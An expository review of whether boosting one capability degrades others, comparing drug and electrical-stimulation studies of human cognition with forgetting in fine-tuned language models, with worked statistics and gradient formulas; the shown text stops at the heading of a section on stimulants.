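# Whether boosting one capability degrades others, in brains and in fine-tuned models

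## What counts as a trade-off between capabilities

Neuroscientists ask whether drugs and brain stimulation that strengthen one ability weaken others, and by how much. AI researchers ask the same about fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of data or tasks. Colzato, Hommel and Beste (2020), in *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement*, cite an experiment by Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh in which electrical stimulation of one brain area helped volunteers learn numerical material but made their use of it less automatic. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared eight language models fine-tuned on programming with the general models they came from. They found that the average score had risen from 20.1% to 55.5% on a coding test but dropped from 75.0% to 45.1% on a test of following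 instructions.

Both results look like cases where improving one skill weakened another. Whether they count as trade-offs depends on the definition, because people use the term for at least four different things, some of which involve no loss of ability.

### Capabilities and how they affect each other

A capability is what a person, animal or model can do under good conditions, such as being rested and having clear instructions and a fair chance to answer. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, call what a system tends to do by default a propensity. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), more of a capability consistently helps a system succeed, while too much or too little of a propensity can do harm. For example, a model that is too ready to answer will bluff, and one that is too reluctant will be useless.

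Researchers infer a capability from performance on particular occasions, and the inference can be wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, which checks whether a subject understands that someone else can be mistaken. A model may be unable to answer in the required format but still show this ability in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Questions can also be ambiguous, and scoring programs can misread correct answers. For such reasons, *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar questions and does not count a single failed question as evidence that a capability is missing.

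*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) puts much the same idea into a formula. A capability is present in a model if

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P}\,[\,m(q,p)\,] \ge \tau$$

where *q* is a question drawn from a set *Q*, *p* is one of the many ways *P* of phrasing the prompt, *m* is the score, and *τ* is a baseline, for example the score from guessing. The average has to stay clearly above the baseline and survive small rewordings. The paper also separates latent capabilities, which prompting or a similar intervention can bring out, from absent ones, which only training can supply. Under good conditions a latent capability still shows, so a model whose ability has merely become latent has not lost it.

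A trade-off occurs when a change that improves one capability causes another to get worse. Two scores moving in opposite directions are not enough to establish a trade-off, because they may have changed for unrelated reasons. In transfer, by contrast, training on one task improves performance on another. A single change can easily produce both, helping a neighbouring skill and damaging a distant one.

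Cognitive flexibility, which comes up often in research on brains, is the ability to switch tasks, drop an outdated rule or find a new approach. Colzato and colleagues contrast it with persistence, which means sticking to one goal and shutting out everything else. They argue that the better someone concentrates on what matters for the task, the more likely that person is to miss something off-task that would have been worth noticing. If the researchers are right, flexibility is the first capability to check for losses when concentration improves.

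### How a model or a brain changes

A language model is a network of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. Training adjusts the weights when the model's output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, and it learns to predict how each passage continues. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a lot of information but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

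Fine-tuning comes next and takes several forms. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, such as worked programming problems. In preference training, people compare or rate answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts and receives a score, called a reward, for each. The reward can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, often from a computer that checks the result. Developers may use several of these methods in turn, testing the model in between.

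Each training step normally starts from the weights the previous one produced. A developer who wants a model to write better code adjusts the same network that produces its French and arithmetic, because the model has no separate coding module.

Researchers have more ways to boost a capability in brains. Practice is the closest to fine-tuning, since it changes the connections between neurons through repeated use. Drugs act on chemical messengers such as dopamine and noradrenaline, which affect many abilities at once. Transcranial direct current stimulation sends a weak current through electrodes on the scalp and changes how readily the tissue underneath responds. In animals, researchers can also change how the brain develops from the start, by altering a gene or by breeding from the best learners for many generations.

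For experiments, the biggest difference between brains and models is that only models can be copied. A developer can keep the old version of a model, ask both versions the same questions, and attribute any change in the answers to the training.

### Four kinds of cost

Methylphenidate (Ritalin) provides a good example of a true trade-off. In a review, Colzato and colleagues report that the drug helps people hold on to what they have in mind but makes them worse at updating it when they should. This counts as a trade-off because one intervention moves the two abilities in opposite directions, and there is a plausible reason why it would. However, the review also cites experiments in which earlier practice on the task reversed the drug's effect.

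A side effect is damage to something other than a capability, such as health, mood or conduct. Modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, can restore the performance of sleep-deprived people to nearly its normal level, but it also leaves them overconfident about how well they are doing. Colzato and colleagues think this could encourage them to take unrealistic risks. The overconfidence is a borderline case, because accurate self-assessment could reasonably be counted as a capability, which would make this a trade-off. An effect on blood pressure would be a clearer example of a side effect.

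Opportunity cost arises when time or data devoted to one skill is unavailable for another, even if the other skill is undamaged. A violinist who spends an hour practising instead of playing chess ends up a weaker chess player than she might have been, though no weaker than she was. Similarly, *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that language models do worse in languages that are rare in their training data. Having less to learn from can produce this gap without harming a model's command of those languages. The test is to add time or data for the neglected skill. If it catches up while the favoured skill stays where it was, the gap came from too little time or data. Disuse is easier to mistake for interference between skills, because an unpractised skill can decline and a careless observer will blame whatever the person was practising instead.

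The last case, and the easiest to mistake for a real loss, is a changed default, where the ability survives but the subject no longer uses it unprompted. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) demonstrated such a case in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a small model on facts about 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, then began teaching it about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10%.

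Despite this severe drop in accuracy, the model still had most of the knowledge but had lost the ability to produce it in reply to a question. The team briefly retrained the damaged model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The facts about one invented person can't be inferred from those about another, so the retraining could not have supplied the missing answers. Accuracy on the untouched half returned to nearly 100% for models from those first 150 steps, and to 96% for the model at the end of the new training. The missing four points at the end may well be real forgetting, which means the loss, after further training, of performance a model had before.

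The measured loss also depends on when the model is tested. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained models on similar invented biographies and found that recall of one set of old facts collapsed, partly recovered while training still used only new facts, and then slowly declined. A single test at the lowest point would have shown a far larger loss than one a little later.

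Some of the losses that Tang and colleagues report are hard to classify for this reason. They fine-tuned models to estimate a meal's nutrients from an English description, and one of these models responds to "Hello, world!" with a figure for carbohydrates. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has forgotten how to respond to anything other than food. It may have, but it is just as possible that the model can still distinguish a greeting from a meal description, and that training has made one answer format so dominant that it responds to both in the same way. In another of their examples, a model fine-tuned on mathematics can presumably still write a lowercase r, but it uses a capital R in its correct solution to a polynomial problem after being told to use only lowercase letters.

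Whether an ability is lost or only hidden hardly matters to the model's users, since the answer is wrong either way. But a little retraining may bring back a hidden ability, so the difference matters a great deal to anyone who hopes a dangerous one is gone.

### What an average can hide

Developers and journalists like to sum up a model in one number, usually an average over several tests. The following figures are invented.

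| Ability | Score before training | Score after training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50 | 68 | +18 |
| Programming | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Following instructions | 75 | 58 | −17 |
| Replying in the user's language | 75 | 68 | −7 |
| **Average** | **65** | **65** | **0** |

The training made the model much better at mathematics, but the model now often ignores what the user asked for. These changes cancel out in the bottom row, so the average shows no effect. If the set had included two more mathematics tests, the average would have gone up, and the developer could have announced an all-round improvement.

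Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, fine-tuned an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model on legal material. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, rose by 0.4%, and its score on IFEval, a standard test of following instructions, rose by 0.7%, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%. The first two scores alone would have made the model look stable. Even the score on a single test is an average, so it can stay the same while the model starts getting some questions right and others wrong.

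Averages over people can mislead in the same way. Colzato and colleagues describe evidence that amphetamine improves performance in people who start out low and worsens it in people who start out high. They explain this with an inverted U, in which performance is best at an intermediate level of the brain's chemical messengers, so the same increase helps people below the peak and harms those above it. A trial with equal numbers of both could find no average effect even if the drug changed nearly everyone's performance.

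### What a convincing test needs

A before-and-after table like the one above doesn't show what caused the changes, so a test needs a control group or a baseline. Volunteers get better at a task through repetition, worse through boredom, and may improve because they expect to. Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh therefore gave one of their three groups sham stimulation, so that these volunteers believed they were getting the treatment, according to MIT Technology Review's *Brain-Boosting Technique Might Help Some Functions While Hurting Others* (2013).

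The obvious baseline for a fine-tuned model is the same model before the training. Comparing the two can show that the training weakened other abilities, but not whether improvement at the target skill was the cause. To test that, a researcher needs a second copy of the model that has had a similar amount of training on something else. Thede and colleagues made such a comparison by replacing the legal data with an equal amount of general instruction data. Some abilities then held up better and others worse, with no consistent advantage for the general data. Much of the loss therefore seems to come with further training of almost any kind, rather than from gaining legal skill in particular.

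Training settings can also make a trade-off look larger than it has to be. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found that suitable settings brought similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting. An experiment that tries only one set of settings measures the forgetting under those settings, and better ones might have caused less.

The test also has to cover abilities that nobody tried to improve. Colzato and colleagues say that losses from cognitive enhancement can escape notice partly because experimenters did not assess other functions. AI research has had similar gaps. Thede and colleagues compared 13 earlier studies of forgetting in language models and found that most had measured factual knowledge, while none had measured the use of software tools or consistency over a long conversation. Their own test suite draws on 28 existing benchmarks and sorts the results into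 what a model can do with ideal prompting, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions. Sorting the results this way helps to detect changed defaults, but when a score has dropped, a retraining check like that of Zheng and colleagues is stronger evidence.

Testing more abilities also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a researcher tests 20 unaffected abilities and accepts a one-in-20 risk of a false alarm on each, on average one will appear to have changed by chance. A loss that someone predicted, or that appears again in a second experiment, therefore deserves much more weight than the worst result in a long list.

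Finally there have to be enough subjects. The stimulation experiment had 19 volunteers, by Gizmodo's account, which leaves six or seven to a group, few enough for one unusual person to shift the result. With models, the number of questions matters as well as the number of models. On a test of 100 independent questions, a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

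or five percentage points, so a drop of three points could easily be luck. With 10,000 questions the standard error shrinks to half a point, and the same drop would be hard to dismiss. More questions do not help with luck in the training itself, however. Two runs of the same recipe can produce somewhat different models, and only repeating the training shows how different.

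## Theoretical reasons to expect a cost, and reasons not to

Predictions about which abilities should get worse when another improves come from evolutionary biology, the calculus of how networks learn, and simple reasoning about scarce resources. They differ on how often an improvement has a downside, and on whether that downside has to be a decline in another ability.

### Why evolution has not made us smarter

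Mice whose brains make extra copies of one receptor remember better, and the molecular change looks trivial. If better memory were always an advantage, natural selection should have spread such a change long ago, yet the psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig know of no natural population that has it. They raised this puzzle in 2011 and returned to the subject in a book chapter, *The evolutionary limits to neuroenhancement* (2017).

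They attribute this to selection having to compromise between competing demands. A wider pelvis would make childbirth safer but walking upright less efficient, so the human pelvis is ideal for neither. They expect similar compromises in the mind, both within a single task and between tasks.

Within a task, the compromise is often about when to stop. Someone who has to name as many animals as possible might list pets until the easy ones run out, then move on to farm animals. Moving on too early wastes easy answers, and moving on too late wastes time. Let *F(t)* be what a person gains from *t* seconds on one category, and *T* the time that switching takes. The gain per second is then

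$$R(t) = \frac{F(t)}{t+T}$$

The average gain per second is highest when one more second on the same category would add no more than that average. Hills and Hertwig illustrate this with *F(t)* = 1 − e^(−0.6*t*) and a switching time of five seconds. The best stay is then about 2.9 seconds, which gives 0.104 per second, compared with 0.075 for a one-second stay and 0.067 for a ten-second stay.

A drug that makes people stick with things for longer would therefore help someone who moves on after one second and harm someone who already stays for three. This is the same inverted U that Colzato and colleagues use to explain the amphetamine findings, but it follows from the structure of the task and requires no assumption about brain chemistry. This alone is not a trade-off between capabilities, because too much of the drug worsens performance on the same task it was supposed to improve.

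For costs between tasks, Hills and Hertwig assume that improving one ability worsens another and that each has diminishing returns. Suppose, for example, that two abilities share 100 units of some resource, and the score on each is the square root of its share. An even split gives 7.07 on both. Moving ten units from the second ability to the first raises one score by 0.67 and lowers the other by 0.75, so the loss is larger than the gain. Hills and Hertwig argue that this asymmetry must hold for any trait that evolution has settled at its best value, because otherwise selection would have kept changing the trait.

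The asymmetry disappears if the starting split is poor. With a split of 30 to 70, moving the same ten units to the first ability improves it by 0.85, while the second loses 0.62. So a good deal depends on whether evolution has found the best split, and on what that split was best for.

### What natural selection leaves open

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already put the argument more bluntly in *Algernon's Law* (1996): "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." He named the rule after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. The writer Gwern later took up the idea in *The Algernon Argument* (2010). The rule is limited to simple, major enhancements because selection could easily have missed a small improvement or one that needs many coordinated changes.

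Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned this suspicion into a test for proposed enhancements. Their "evolutionary optimality challenge" asks why, if the change would be an improvement, we haven't evolved it already. A proposal that has no answer probably has a hidden cost. They accept three kinds of answer.

The trade-offs have changed since the human brain evolved, and they can involve food or safety as well as ability. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy. A brain that used even more was dangerous for people who were often short of food, but the extra energy use would matter little to someone with plenty to eat. The demands on the brain have changed too. Nobody needed to read before writing existed, and hunter-gatherers seem to have had little use for numbers beyond five or ten. In an updated version of the argument, *The Evolutionary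 Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) suggests that a greater capacity for abstract symbols might now be worth having even if it left less of the cortex for smell or for finding one's way by landmarks.

Bostrom and Sandberg call the second kind of answer value discordance, meaning that people want something evolution did not reward. Contraception is the obvious example. Greater mathematical ability might also improve someone's life without giving them more descendants. But they require anyone who gives this answer to explain how the enhancement would have reduced reproduction, and to judge that effect acceptable. If no plausible effect comes to mind, there may be an important one that nobody has noticed.

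The remaining answer is that evolution could not get there, or hasn't had time. It cannot build silicon chips out of proteins. It can also get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse even though a large one would help. Bostrom and Sandberg give the appendix as an example: a smaller one is more prone to appendicitis, so selection may be unable to shrink it away gradually. As for time, a mutation that raises reproductive success by a fraction *s* needs roughly

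$$\frac{\ln(9999)}{s} \approx \frac{9.2}{s}$$

generations to spread from 0.01% of a large, well-mixed population to half of it. For an advantage of 0.1% that is about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years by Bostrom and Sandberg's reckoning. An advantage of 10% would need only 92 generations.

These answers expose a gap in the argument as a reason to expect trade-offs between capabilities. Natural selection acts on reproduction, so the most it can imply is that an easy enhancement would have reduced reproduction among our ancestors. That reduction may have come from hunger, difficult births or disease. An intervention could improve every mental ability psychologists can measure while increasing appetite, and the evolutionary argument would still hold.

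The argument is also hard to refute. If a drug had no cost, a defender could nearly always use one of the three answers to explain why afterwards. Bostrom and Sandberg avoid this problem by asking for the answer before the experiment. Hills and Hertwig's version makes firmer predictions. It says that people who already perform well should gain least or get worse, and that where two abilities compete, the loss should exceed the gain. A series of well-designed trials in which strong performers gained as much as weak ones, with no losses elsewhere, would count heavily against this version.

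A general language model isn't already as good at programming as a fine-tuned one because its developers trained it mainly to predict all sorts of text, while their customers want working code, and because training stopped when the time or money ran out. These reasons explain the gap without a hidden cost. However, a system already tuned to the best compromise among many demands still can't do better on one without doing worse on the rest.

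### How a training step on one task affects another

For networks, a little calculus makes this precise. A model's loss on a task is a number that measures how wrong its outputs are, so lower is better. The gradient of the loss lists how steeply it rises as each weight increases. To improve at task A, training moves the weights a small distance *h* in the direction opposite to A's gradient, *g_A*. If *g_B* is the gradient for another task, B, then B's loss changes by about

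$$\Delta L_B \approx -h\,(g_A \cdot g_B)$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the total is positive, the step also helps B, which is called transfer. If it is negative, the gradients oppose each other and B gets worse.

Suppose a toy network has two weights, with *h* = 0.1, *g_A* = (1, 0) and *g_B* = (−0.6, 0.8). The dot product is 1 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 = −0.6, so the step lowers A's loss by 0.1 and raises B's by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. If the first entry of *g_B* were +0.6, the step would lower B's loss by 0.06.

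This step damaged B, but other steps from the same starting point would not have. The three steps below all have length 0.1 and differ only in direction.

| Direction of the step | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Against A's gradient | −0.100 | +0.060 |
| The same, minus the part that affects B | −0.080 | 0 |
| Against the sum of both gradients | −0.045 | −0.045 |

A developer who trains only on A gets the result in the first row, because nothing in the training data leads toward the alternatives. Including some of B's data, as in replay, gives a result closer to the last row, where A improves more slowly but performance on neither task falls. A step that helps both tasks exists whenever neither gradient is zero and the two do not point in exactly opposite directions.

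If two tasks use entirely separate weights, the dot product of their gradients is zero, and a small training step on one doesn't affect the other. Tasks that share weights can still interfere very little, because two random directions in a space with a billion dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of around 0.00003 (a cosine of 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite one). But real tasks are not random. They share vocabulary, grammar and reasoning steps, and this overlap makes both transfer and interference possible.

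The formula above leaves out the curvature of B's loss, which matters most when the model is already as good at B as it can get. At such a minimum *g_B* is zero, so the first formula predicts no change. The next term in the expansion gives

$$\Delta L_B \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,h^2\, g_A^{\top} H_B\, g_A$$

where *H_B* is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply B's loss curves in each direction. At a minimum this quantity can't be negative. If the loss has a curvature of 4 along the direction of the step, then with *h* = 0.1 and a gradient of length 1, B's loss rises by ½ × 0.01 × 4 = 0.02. A step along a flat direction costs nothing to this order.

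A small step away from a minimum raises the loss only slightly, but doubling the distance quadruples the increase. One step of 0.1 raises B's loss by 0.02, so ten such steps in the same direction raise it by 2, rather than 0.2. After the first step the model is no longer at B's minimum, so B now has a nonzero gradient, which opposes any further step in the same direction.

A pretrained model learned from a mixture of tasks, so it is unlikely to be at a minimum for any one of them. Suppose it has reached the minimum of the combined loss for two equally weighted tasks, A and B. The two tasks' gradients are then equal and opposite, so any small step that improves A makes B worse by slightly more, because of the curvature at the minimum. This is Hills and Hertwig's asymmetry in networks. If the mixture has a thousand tasks, improving one makes the other 999 worse in total, although some of them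 may improve.

Large models satisfy these assumptions only in part. Developers usually stop pretraining while the overall loss is still falling, so some changes to the weights would still improve many tasks at once. Fine-tuning also takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way. Common training methods rescale the gradient separately for each weight, so the step may not point in the direction the formula assumes. A rise in loss also doesn't necessarily mean the model has become less capable. A model may become less confident in a correct answer and still give it, or, as in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, keep facts that it no longer produces when asked.

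Researchers can still test the formulas by measuring the gradients before training, predicting which tasks will suffer, and checking whether they do. If the first formula is right, halving a small step should halve the damage, whereas near a minimum it should cut the damage to a quarter. Because the dot product is the same in either order, a small plain gradient step on programming should harm translation as much as an equivalent step on translation harms programming, if both start from the same weights. A large, repeatable difference would show that something other than opposing gradients was involved.

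The derivation is less useful for brains. It applies even if neurons don't learn by gradient descent, because if performance varies smoothly, any small change in the connections affects performance on a second task by roughly the slope of that performance along the change. But nobody can measure those slopes across a living brain, so a neuroscientist can't use the formula to predict which ability a drug will weaken.

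### When a loss is unavoidable

Colzato and colleagues make a much stronger claim about brains. They argue that because the brain's capacity is limited, improving one function or making it more efficient must involve some loss in another. They call this a net zero-sum framework and trace it to game theory, where, they say, one party's gain corresponds to another's loss.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, but game theory also covers many games in which both sides can gain. Limited capacity doesn't imply a trade-off either, since a company with a fixed budget can still produce more of everything if it has been wasting money. If a mental function becomes more efficient, in the ordinary sense of needing less of the shared resource to do the same work, that should leave more for everything else.

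The argument requires a frontier, which is the outer edge of all the combinations of two abilities that a system could reach with its present resources. A system on the frontier can't improve one ability without weakening the other, but a system inside it can improve at both.

Slack can come from idle capacity or from duplicated information that could be stored once. Suppose a network has room for ten units of information, and two skills each need six. Stored separately, they need twelve, so one skill has to get worse. If three of the units are the same for both skills, storing those units once reduces the total to nine, and both skills fit with one unit left over.

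Brains use a lot of energy, which suggests that evolution would not have kept much idle tissue. This favours Colzato and colleagues. But the brain's resources are not strictly fixed. Bostrom and Sandberg cite experiments in which raising people's blood glucose improved their performance on demanding tasks. A brain that is efficient for hunter-gatherer life may also be badly organised for algebra until someone teaches it. The general factor, the single statistical dimension behind much of the correlation among ability scores, doesn't settle whether improving one ability harms others, because people may differ in their total resources while each person still has to divide them among abilities.

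Capabilities can also conflict because they need opposite settings of the same system, even when resources are plentiful. Colzato and colleagues suggest that the brain balances persistence against flexibility partly through its signal-to-noise ratio, which is how far relevant activity stands out from the background. A high ratio would favour persistence and a low one flexibility, so extra neurons would not remove the conflict. The two settings exclude each other at any one moment, but a healthy person can switch between them, persisting with a tax return in the morning and thinking flexibly in a brainstorming session after lunch. The conflict therefore need not limit what the person can do under good conditions. A drug that holds the setting in place for several hours could create a trade-off by preventing the switch.

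This hypothesis is easier to test than the general zero-sum claim because it specifies which ability should get worse. No finite set of tests could disprove the claim that some loss must exist somewhere. To make that claim testable, its defenders need to say which function competes with the enhanced one and how large a loss they expect.

After ordinary training, large models are very unlikely to be on their frontier, where improving one capability must worsen another. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* found settings that kept most of the benefit of fine-tuning with little or no forgetting, so the usual losses were avoidable. If limited capacity is the main cause of forgetting, larger models should forget less after the same training, and forgetting should become severe as a model nears its capacity. If the main cause is poor training choices, replaying old data or lowering the learning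 rate should reduce forgetting even when the model's size stays the same.

To show that a particular loss was avoidable, researchers need only one version of the model, with the same number of weights, that matches the fine-tuned version on the new task and the original on the old ones. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the loss was unavoidable, because they may not have tried the right training method. Experiments on people have the same problem, and it is harder to work around because nobody can copy a brain and try a different dose.

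## Experiments that enhance human cognition

Many experiments on cognitive enhancement test only the ability they are meant to improve. Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh also tested a second ability, and their 2013 experiment has become the standard example of enhancement that improves one ability while impairing another.

### Learning invented numbers

Time magazine described an experiment in which 19 young adults spent six days learning a set of symbols that stood for numbers. One group received 20 minutes of weak electrical current a day over the posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, which is critical for processing numbers. A second group received it over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, which contributes to learning more generally. The rest received sham stimulation, which caused the same tingling.

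In the first test, the volunteers saw two symbols and chose the one that stood for the larger number. Faster answers meant better learning. In the second, one symbol was printed larger than the other, and they had to judge the printed size and ignore the number. This sounds easier, but people who read the symbols automatically can't help noticing when the bigger print shows the smaller number, and the conflict slows them down. Psychologists therefore use the delay as a measure of automaticity:

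$$I = RT_{\text{conflict}} - RT_{\text{agreement}}$$

where *RT* is the average response time. The larger *I* is, the more automatic the reading.

Compared with the sham group, the parietal group learned the symbols faster but read them less automatically, while the prefrontal group learned them more slowly but read them more automatically. This pattern, called a double dissociation, is harder to explain away than a single loss, because a current that only tired or distracted people should have made both groups worse on both measures.

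However, the volunteers with "impaired" automaticity were the least distracted by the irrelevant numbers, which is an advantage when judging print size. The researchers' explanation is that these volunteers had not fully absorbed the symbols' meanings. Better concentration on size would also shorten the delay these numbers caused, and the delay alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. According to Time, the stimulation had no effect on either task with ordinary numbers, so the impairment was confined to the newly learned symbols.

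The groups were also tiny. In a simple comparison of two groups of six, the averages must differ by about 1.3 standard deviations to reach the usual threshold for significance. If the true effect were 0.3 standard deviations, an experiment of this size would usually miss it, and any significant result would exaggerate it at least fourfold. Testing people repeatedly over six days makes each person's score more reliable but can't make up for having so few people.

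### Later results with number tasks

*Modulating Neuronal Activity Produces Specific and Long-Lasting Changes in Numerical Competence* (2010) describes a similar, earlier experiment by Cohen Kadosh's team, with five people in each group. Volunteers with the positive electrode over the right parietal lobe and the negative one over the left did better than the sham group at placing the symbols on a number line and on the automaticity test. Swapping the electrodes made people worse at both. Learning and automaticity rose and fell together, the opposite of what the team found in 2013.

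Hussain, Davis and Benn partly repeated the 2010 experiment in *A single tDCS session can enhance numerical competence* (2024). Ten people received one session of real stimulation and nine received a sham, and all of them then practised at home for four days. The stimulated group placed the symbols more accurately on the line, but the groups did not differ in automaticity. The researchers therefore detected no loss alongside the gain, although with only 19 people they could easily have missed a moderate loss.

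Cohen Kadosh told MIT Technology Review that his team had not seen the same trade-off with some other tasks, and that better stimulation settings might reduce it. *Understanding the Effects of Transcranial Electrical Stimulation in Numerical Cognition* (Lazzaro, Fucà and colleagues, 2022) reviews 26 reports, 20 of which found that stimulation improved number skills. In one experiment it describes, current over the left parietal cortex made people faster at large additions and subtractions but less accurate at small ones, which looks like a trade-off within arithmetic.

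Another experiment in the same review is better evidence that enhancing one skill does not generally degrade others, because it tested several untrained skills. Volunteers practised judging quantities for five days while receiving random noise stimulation, a weak current that fluctuates irregularly, over the parietal cortex. They improved more than the comparison groups, and the benefit was still present four months later. The groups did not differ in ordinary arithmetic, approximate arithmetic or the automatic reading of numbers. The same team later found similar results in a sample that included elderly people.

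Even the benefits of stimulation are uncertain. The count of 20 successes out of 26 overstates them if failed experiments are less likely to be published. *Probing Our Built-in Calculator* reviews one of the larger experiments, which had 137 people in seven groups. Direct current over the prefrontal or parietal cortex had no effect on learning arithmetic facts, but alternating current at one frequency helped. *Low to No Effect* found that noise stimulation of the parietal cortex did not improve two-digit addition.

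Santarnecchi, Brem and colleagues (2015), in *Enhancing Cognition using Transcranial Electrical Stimulation*, cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that found no significant effect of single sessions of direct current stimulation on cognition. They attribute this partly to small samples and to combining different procedures. They also think that a gain on one task can occur with or without a loss elsewhere. If they are right, the 2013 result may be real but still be weak evidence about enhancement in general.

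### When the volunteers are already experts

Krause, Dresler and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroenhancement of High-Level Cognition*, tried noise stimulation on G.M., the world champion in mental calculation. He saw numbers of 100 or 120 digits, each the product of 20 six-digit primes, and had to find one of the primes. Over six usable sessions, he was neither faster nor slower with real stimulation over the prefrontal cortex than with sham stimulation. His accuracy was almost 11% lower with real stimulation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

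The team then asked six postgraduate students in mathematics and statistics to do problems such as 34 × 76 in their heads. On average they got 68% right with the sham and only 37.5% with the real current. The test statistic shows that all six solved fewer problems under stimulation. If the current did nothing, the chance of all six changing in the same direction would be

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 = \tfrac{1}{32} \approx 0.03$$

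This is the strongest result the test could give with six people. But a drop of 31 percentage points is very large for a weak current, and a larger experiment might well find a smaller drop.

Noise stimulation of the same area had previously helped ordinary adults with arithmetic, and Krause and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. One is that the brain resists being pushed beyond a certain level of excitability, so a brain already close to that level would benefit little. The other is stochastic resonance, in which random noise occasionally lifts a weak signal over the threshold for detection. Noise can't help a signal already above the threshold, and may mask it.

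Neither experiment showed a trade-off between capabilities, because the ability that suffered was the one the researchers were trying to improve. But both fit Hills and Hertwig's evolutionary prediction that people who already perform well should gain least. Anxiety can also matter. In *Cognitive enhancement or cognitive cost*, Sarkar, Dowker and Cohen Kadosh gave the same prefrontal stimulation to people with different levels of anxiety about mathematics. According to Lazzaro and colleagues, anxious participants became faster at simple arithmetic decisions, while calm ones became slower.

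### Competition or an inverted U

Colzato and colleagues explain such results with two principles. The first, which is the basis of their net zero-sum proposal, is that brain networks compete for limited capacity. Brem, Fried and colleagues (2014) trace the proposal to the assumption that brain resources obey the conservation of energy, and think it is helpful only if its limits are tightly defined. They are right to be cautious, since the brain constantly takes in fuel from the blood.

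Competition between particular networks is more plausible than a fixed total, but it doesn't easily explain the 2013 experiment. Lazzaro and colleagues report that as children master numbers, brain activity shifts from prefrontal towards parietal areas and number processing becomes more automatic. This shift suggests that parietal stimulation should help automaticity, but in the 2013 experiment it did the opposite. If the experiment had found the same dissociation with the areas reversed, competition could have explained that too.

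The second principle, nonlinearity, is the inverted U that they also use to explain the amphetamine findings. For a chemical messenger such as dopamine, a simple version is

$$S(d) = S_{\max} - k\,(d - d^*)^2$$

where *d* is the dopamine level, *d\** the best level for the task, and *k* a measure of how sharply performance falls away from it. A dose that adds *Δ* changes the score by

$$S(d+\Delta) - S(d) = k\,\Delta\,\bigl[\,2(d^*-d) - \Delta\,\bigr]$$

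The drug therefore helps only people who start more than half a dose below the best level. Anyone who starts closer to it overshoots and ends up worse off.

Two abilities can trade off when they have different best levels. Suppose persistence is best at level 7, flexibility is best at level 5, *k* is 1, and three people each take a dose that raises their level by 1.

| Person's starting level | Change in persistence | Change in flexibility |
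|---|---|---|
| 3 | +7 | +3 |
| 5.5 | +2 | −2 |
| 8 | −3 | −7 |
| **Average** | **+2** | **−2** |

Only the middle person has the perfect trade-off that the average suggests. The first gains on both abilities, and the last loses on both.

If gains and losses always balanced, as the zero-sum view holds, nobody could improve on both abilities, whereas under an inverted U some people should. Colzato and colleagues regard the evidence on individual differences as consistent with the zero-sum view, but much of it would look the same if only the inverted U were true.

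Cools and D'Esposito (2011), in *Inverted-U-Shaped Dopamine Actions on Human Working Memory and Cognitive Control*, apply this idea to specific parts of the brain. In their account, dopamine in the prefrontal cortex helps keep information stable against distraction, while dopamine in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, helps update it. Each area has its own best dopamine level, so the same pill can bring one area closer to its best level and push the other past it.

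Some of the support for an inverted U between dopamine and performance comes from COMT, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, especially in the prefrontal cortex. People with two copies of the "Val" version have a more active enzyme and probably less prefrontal dopamine than people with two copies of the "Met" version. Mattay and colleagues (2003) gave both groups amphetamine and scanned their brains during a memory task. On the drug, the Val group's prefrontal cortex worked more efficiently, whereas the Met group did worse when the task was hard. However, a meta-analysis by Barnett and colleagues (2008) found little if any association between COMT and cognitive ability, so the gene doesn't reliably predict where a person sits on the curve.

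Colzato and colleagues describe another test, which used blink rate as an indirect sign of dopamine in the striatum. People with medium blink rates did best at brainstorming. Putting people in a good mood, which is supposed to raise dopamine, helped those with low blink rates but not those with medium rates. The curve also predicts this, but blink rate and mood are stand-ins for dopamine levels, which nobody measured directly.

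Valium impairs memory for things people learn after taking it, but can improve memory for things they learned shortly before. A common explanation is that fewer new memories form to interfere with the older ones. If so, old and new material compete within a single ability.

### Stimulants and the quality of effort

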